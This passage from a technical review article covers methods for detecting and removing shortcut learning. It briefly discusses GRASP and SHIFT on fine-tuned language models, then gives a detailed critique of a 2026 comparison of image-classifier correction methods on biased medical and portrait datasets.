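Concept ablation, an earlier method, removes chosen directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning. The labelled direction comes from comparing activity on harmful and harmless answers, and blocking it worked well after one pass over the data (0.6% and 1.0%) but less well after two. GRASP removed the harmful answers without labels and kept most of the task performance. This is also evidence that the first part was not the task, since blocking the task would have ruined the results in the last column.

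The other experiments, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave less decisive results. After fine-tuning on 7,049 conversations with subtly bad medical advice, 2.7% of the model's coherent answers to the general questions were harmful. GRASP reduced this to 0.5%, from about 20 answers to about 4, and the model followed the medical instructions as closely as before. Removing the direction from the model's activity after fine-tuning reduced it to 0.3%, but the model followed those instructions much less closely and refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

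In the third experiment, the training data were financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Standard fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it to 0.397. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report better financial content with GRASP than with standard fine-tuning, 0.99 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the original model scored 1.69, so both methods made the advice worse. The experiment shows that GRASP limits political drift, but it provides little evidence that GRASP preserves a useful skill.

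### A model without an earlier version

To compute ΔW, a tester needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. If the developer has published both models, the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for a dominant direction without any training data. Preventing the shortcut with GRASP requires repeating the fine-tuning on the original examples. ΔW contains only what fine-tuning added, so a shortcut from pretraining would not appear in it.

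SHIFT doesn't require an earlier version of the model. It works on a frozen model if the tester has the model's weights, a sparse autoencoder for it, and labelled examples for tracing the classifier's answers to internal features. These examples can be as biased as the training data. If no autoencoder exists, the tester has to train one, which becomes expensive for large models.

GRASP would not have solved the biography problem even with full access. Marks and colleagues kept the language model frozen, so training changed only the linear classifier's weights. With two classes, these weights form a single direction that mixes gender with occupation. Splitting it into parts returns the same direction, and blocking that direction would remove the whole classifier. The assumption that the task is varied would probably fail too, since telling nurses from professors is a single distinction. SHIFT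 could separate gender from occupation because the autoencoder had learned its features from general text, where women are not always nurses.

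## From detection to repair with 1,000 images: the 2026 Berlin comparison

Most of the experiments so far either look for a shortcut or remove one that the researchers already know. A developer has to do both, and mistakes in detection can carry over into the removal. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) of the Technical University of Berlin ran both steps in sequence on biased image classifiers. They clustered heatmaps to find the shortcut, turned the clusters into group labels, and used those labels to correct the classifier. They then repeated the corrections with the true labels, so the difference shows how much the detection errors affected the corrections.

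### Five datasets in nine versions

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (portraits) | Whether the person smiles | Opacity of a watermark in the corner |
| Blond (portraits) | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
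| Follicles (rat ovaries) | Layers of cells around the egg cell | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets each come in two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of the images, so the four groups contain 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appears in half the images of one class and is rare in the other, which gives groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. Delzer and Bender used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each minority group has eight training and two validation images. They chose such small numbers because medical datasets are often small. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images, and they left its natural correlation unchanged. Its smallest group has 93 training images.

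They trained one ResNet-18 from random weights for each version. The network trained on the symmetric Squares reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation images, but on balanced test images its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

### Projecting out a direction or penalising it

Two of the correction methods belong to a family called class artifact compensation, or ClArC. Both start from a concept activation vector v, the direction in a layer's activity that represents the cue. Researchers usually take v from a linear classifier, as in TCAV, but this direction can be wrong. Suppose one neuron responds to the watermark plus noise, and a second responds only to the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the watermark changes only the first neuron, so the watermark's true direction is (1, 0).

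An alternative is to compute

v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where a is the layer's activity and q is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the others. This equals the difference between the mean activity with and without the cue, which is (1, 0) in the example. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compared both kinds of direction with the change in activity when they added a cue to the images. In one network, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, while the classifier directions stayed below 0.6. All the images for this calculation should come from one class, because otherwise v also picks up the core feature.

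Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced the projection method, P-ClArC. It inserts a step into the network that replaces the activity a with

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz,

where v has length 1, I is the identity matrix and z is the mean activity of images without the cue. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 0) and a = (2, 3). The activity along v is 3.6 for this image and 0.6 for z, so the method subtracts 3v and returns (0.2, 0.6). Every image now has the value 0.6 along v, and the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

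The projection also removes anything else that lies along v. Anders and colleagues assume that the network represents all other concepts at right angles to the cue, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. When it is wrong, accuracy can fall sharply. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests, the projection lowered one network's accuracy on ordinary skin-lesion photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes a variant that chooses which directions to suppress for each image.

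Dreyer and colleagues' own method, RR-ClArC, leaves the activity alone and fine-tunes the later layers with a penalty:

L = L_standard + λ · (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

Here f(a) is the list of class scores, and m is a list of numbers that selects the classes to correct. The penalty is zero if a small step along v leaves the selected score unchanged. With v as above, a score whose gradient is (2, 1) adds 4λ to the loss, and one whose gradient is (2, −1) adds 0.16λ. The developer has to freeze the layers that produce a, or the cue could move to a different direction.

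RR-ClArC applies Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty to a direction instead of marked pixels, so it also works for cues that have no separate location in the image. Dreyer and colleagues trained a network on hand X-rays in which extra brightness indicated one class. The network's accuracy on brightened test images was 49.8%. The pixel penalty didn't change that, but RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%.

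### A teacher who judges edited images

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a follicle classifier that heatmaps failed to explain. The heatmaps showed neither the cell layers that should decide the answer nor what the network used instead. The researchers then had a generative model edit the pictures until a classifier changed its answer. In the edited pictures, the follicles were larger or smaller, which pointed to size as the shortcut.

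Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses such edits for repair. Suppose the image generator edits a faintly watermarked portrait of an unsmiling person until the classifier labels it "smiling". If the edit has only made the watermark more opaque, a teacher labels the edited portrait "not smiling", and it joins the training data as an extra image in a minority group. If the edit has produced a real smile, Delzer and Bender discard it. They made four edits of every training and validation image and fine-tuned the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

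The teacher only has to recognise the class, so nobody needs to name the shortcut or label the groups. The method can also create images for an empty group. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, report that it still worked on Squares and Smiling when the cue matched the class in every training image. Such data cannot show which feature is the core one, so the teacher has to supply that information. When they replaced the teacher with random decisions, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

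### Finding the groups

Delzer and Bender inferred the group labels by clustering heatmaps within each class, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with the horse photographs. The table, calculated from the reported percentages, shows how many images they assigned to each minority group and how many of those belonged there. Each minority group actually has 10 images.

| Dataset version | Assigned to a minority group | Correct |
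|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels | |
| Blond, both versions | No usable labels | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 11, in one class only | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 9 |

The labels were almost perfect for background brightness. For the watermark, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there, and for gender the clusters were useless. According to the paper's text, the symmetric Smiling version failed, but the tables include results for that version and not for the asymmetric one. In the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, the minority group's labels were mostly right, but about a third of the labels in the other class were wrong, compared with half for random guessing. On Follicles, between 63% and 97% of the labels were right,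 depending on the group, although the group sizes in that analysis don't match those given for the dataset.

The watermark is harder for the method to detect than the copyright tag it originally found. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, whereas every portrait has a watermark and only its opacity varies. A heatmap can highlight the corner for a faint watermark as well as for an opaque one. There were also only 10 exceptions among the 500 images in a class, too few to form a consistent pattern.

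Even the good labels took a lot of manual work. Four automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They tried many settings, and the choice of layer mattered most. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

Some clusters revealed other cues. One set of tissue images, all from the healthy class, had a black bar across part of the picture. Portraits often grouped by background colour instead of gender. These may be real, unplanned shortcuts that the method correctly detected, but the researchers had no labels to test this. Such clusters are a distraction for a developer who wants to correct the gender shortcut.

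### Repair with the true labels

The next table gives average group accuracy for six of the nine versions. All methods except distillation received the true group labels.

| | Uncorrected | Distillation | Sensitivity penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
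| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

Distillation was best in six of the nine versions and second in two. Averaged over the nine, it gained 19 points, compared with 14 for the sensitivity penalty, 11 for the projection, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for refitting the last layer. By worst-group accuracy, it was best in only four versions. On the symmetric Camelyon17 data, it reached 45.9% in the worst group, while the sensitivity penalty reached 68.7%.

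Distillation did not help on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but nobody knows what a correct edit should look like, and judging the images requires a pathologist. The choice of image editor may matter a great deal. In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues tried three other editors on the symmetric Camelyon17 data, and none improved the classifier.

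### How wrong labels affect the repair

Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with the inferred labels on the five versions where they had usable ones. These are the results for the two ClArC methods, again in average group accuracy.

| | Uncorrected | Projection: true labels | Projection: inferred | Penalty: true labels | Penalty: inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
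| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 65.9% | 64.6% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

Most results got worse, and on Follicles the sensitivity penalty left the classifier less accurate than before the repair. Accuracy with last-layer refitting also fell there, from 82.7% to 76.1%. But the losses weren't consistently larger where the labels were worse. The projection lost 9 points on the asymmetric Squares, where nearly every label was right, and only 1.3 on the symmetric Smiling data, where the labels were poor.

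Wrong labels can do harm in two places, the first of which is the direction v. Among the unsmiling portraits, only 6 of the 30 images labeled as having an opaque watermark really had one, as did 4 of the other 470. The difference between the two means therefore contains only 6/30 − 4/470, or about 19%, of the watermark's real effect, and the rest comes from whatever else distinguishes the 30 portraits. Among the smiling portraits, where 7 of the 12 labels were right, the difference contains about 58% of the effect.

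Wrong labels also affect the choice of the final model, and on the Smiling data this seems to have mattered more. Delzer and Bender looked at the 20 corrected models with the highest validation scores. The twelfth would have done about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels. So a good correction was possible despite the noisy training labels, but a worse one scored higher on the mislabelled validation images.

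### Two validation images per group

Model selection is unreliable here even with perfect labels. For every method except distillation, Delzer and Bender chose settings by average group accuracy on the validation images. Accuracy on a minority group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

Suppose one setting produces a model that classifies 80% of all minority images correctly, and another produces a model that classifies 50% correctly. The symmetric versions have four minority images for validation. The better model gets all four right with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the worse one with probability 0.5⁴, or 6%. That risk would be tolerable with only two candidates. But if a developer tries 20 settings that are all as bad as the second and whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right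 is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)²⁰, or about 72%, which is higher than the better model's 41%. Models trained on the same data make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of settings tried.

Validation scores were also an unreliable guide to test performance in the experiments. On the symmetric Camelyon17 data, the uncorrected network had an average group accuracy of 75.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on the test images. On the asymmetric Blond data, the projection worked best at the sixth layer, but the validation score was highest for the first. The sensitivity penalty is the most vulnerable to this problem because it requires choosing the layer, the type of direction, the form of the penalty and a strength λ between 0.1 and 10 million. Group DRO's results were steadier, probably in part because only its weight penalty had to be tuned.

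More validation images help only up to a point. The smallest follicle group should have about a dozen of them. With inferred labels, however, the validation scores of the 20 best models had no visible relation to their test scores. Even with true labels, the projection with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test images, while another that differed only in how the researchers computed v would have reached 81.1%.

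Distillation avoids group labels in this step too. The developer chooses the model with the highest feedback accuracy, the share of edited validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. In 2023 experiments by Bender and colleagues, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. But this method depends on a good teacher.

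### An unequal contest

The teacher in these experiments was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the same data. Distillation therefore used information about the minority groups that no other method received. The 2023 paper describes such a teacher as unsuitable in practice, because anyone with the balanced data should simply train on them. The teacher network stands in for a human expert, and people did perform well as teachers in small tests, including one on Squares with a much weaker correlation. It is unknown whether a pathologist would agree with the network about edited tissue images.

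A human teacher would have to judge four edits for each of 1,000 images, or about 4,000 in total. Delzer and Bender describe labelling groups by hand as often infeasible, but it would take only 1,000 judgements. Labelling is therefore less work if the developer already knows the cue, while distillation has the advantage when nobody knows what to label.

The comparison isn't independent either, because Bender helped develop distillation and both authors worked on the 2025 paper about it. That paper already contains the same average group accuracies for distillation, Group DRO and the projection on the four symmetric versions and on Follicles, so only the results on the four asymmetric versions are new evidence about how these three methods compare.

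Two of the competitors ran under unfavourable conditions. Refitting the last layer works best with images that the network has not trained on. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from the training images, which left eight per group, 32 in total. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before the repair, so there was almost no loss to reduce. Kirichenko and colleagues had about 125 new images per group, and most of their networks were pretrained. Follicles had 93 images per group, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Refitting the last layer there gained 10 points and came within 1.2 points of distillation, a gap that could easily be chance with about 150 test images.

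Delzer and Bender also suggest that refitting the last layer fails on Squares because the network represents simple features such as brightness in earlier layers. This is unlikely, because their distillation method also changed only the last layer and reached 94.5% on the symmetric version. The final features must therefore have contained enough information about the square, and the results differed because of the images used for refitting.

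Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage. Sagawa and colleagues use it to train a network from the start, with a strong penalty that prevents memorisation. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that in most cases had already memorised the exceptions, and whose loss was close to zero in every group. A developer can use their comparison to choose which method to try on a finished model with little data, but not to judge how well Group DRO would have worked as prevention.

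The ranking among the ClArC methods, Group DRO and last-layer refitting is also uncertain because each version had only one starting network. Refitting the last layer on the symmetric Camelyon17 data gave 71.9% in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 comparison, although the uncorrected accuracy was the same, so a gap of a few points between two methods in a single row means little. Distillation's 15-point lead on the symmetric Squares is less likely to be due to chance, but part of it may come from what the teacher had learned from balanced data.
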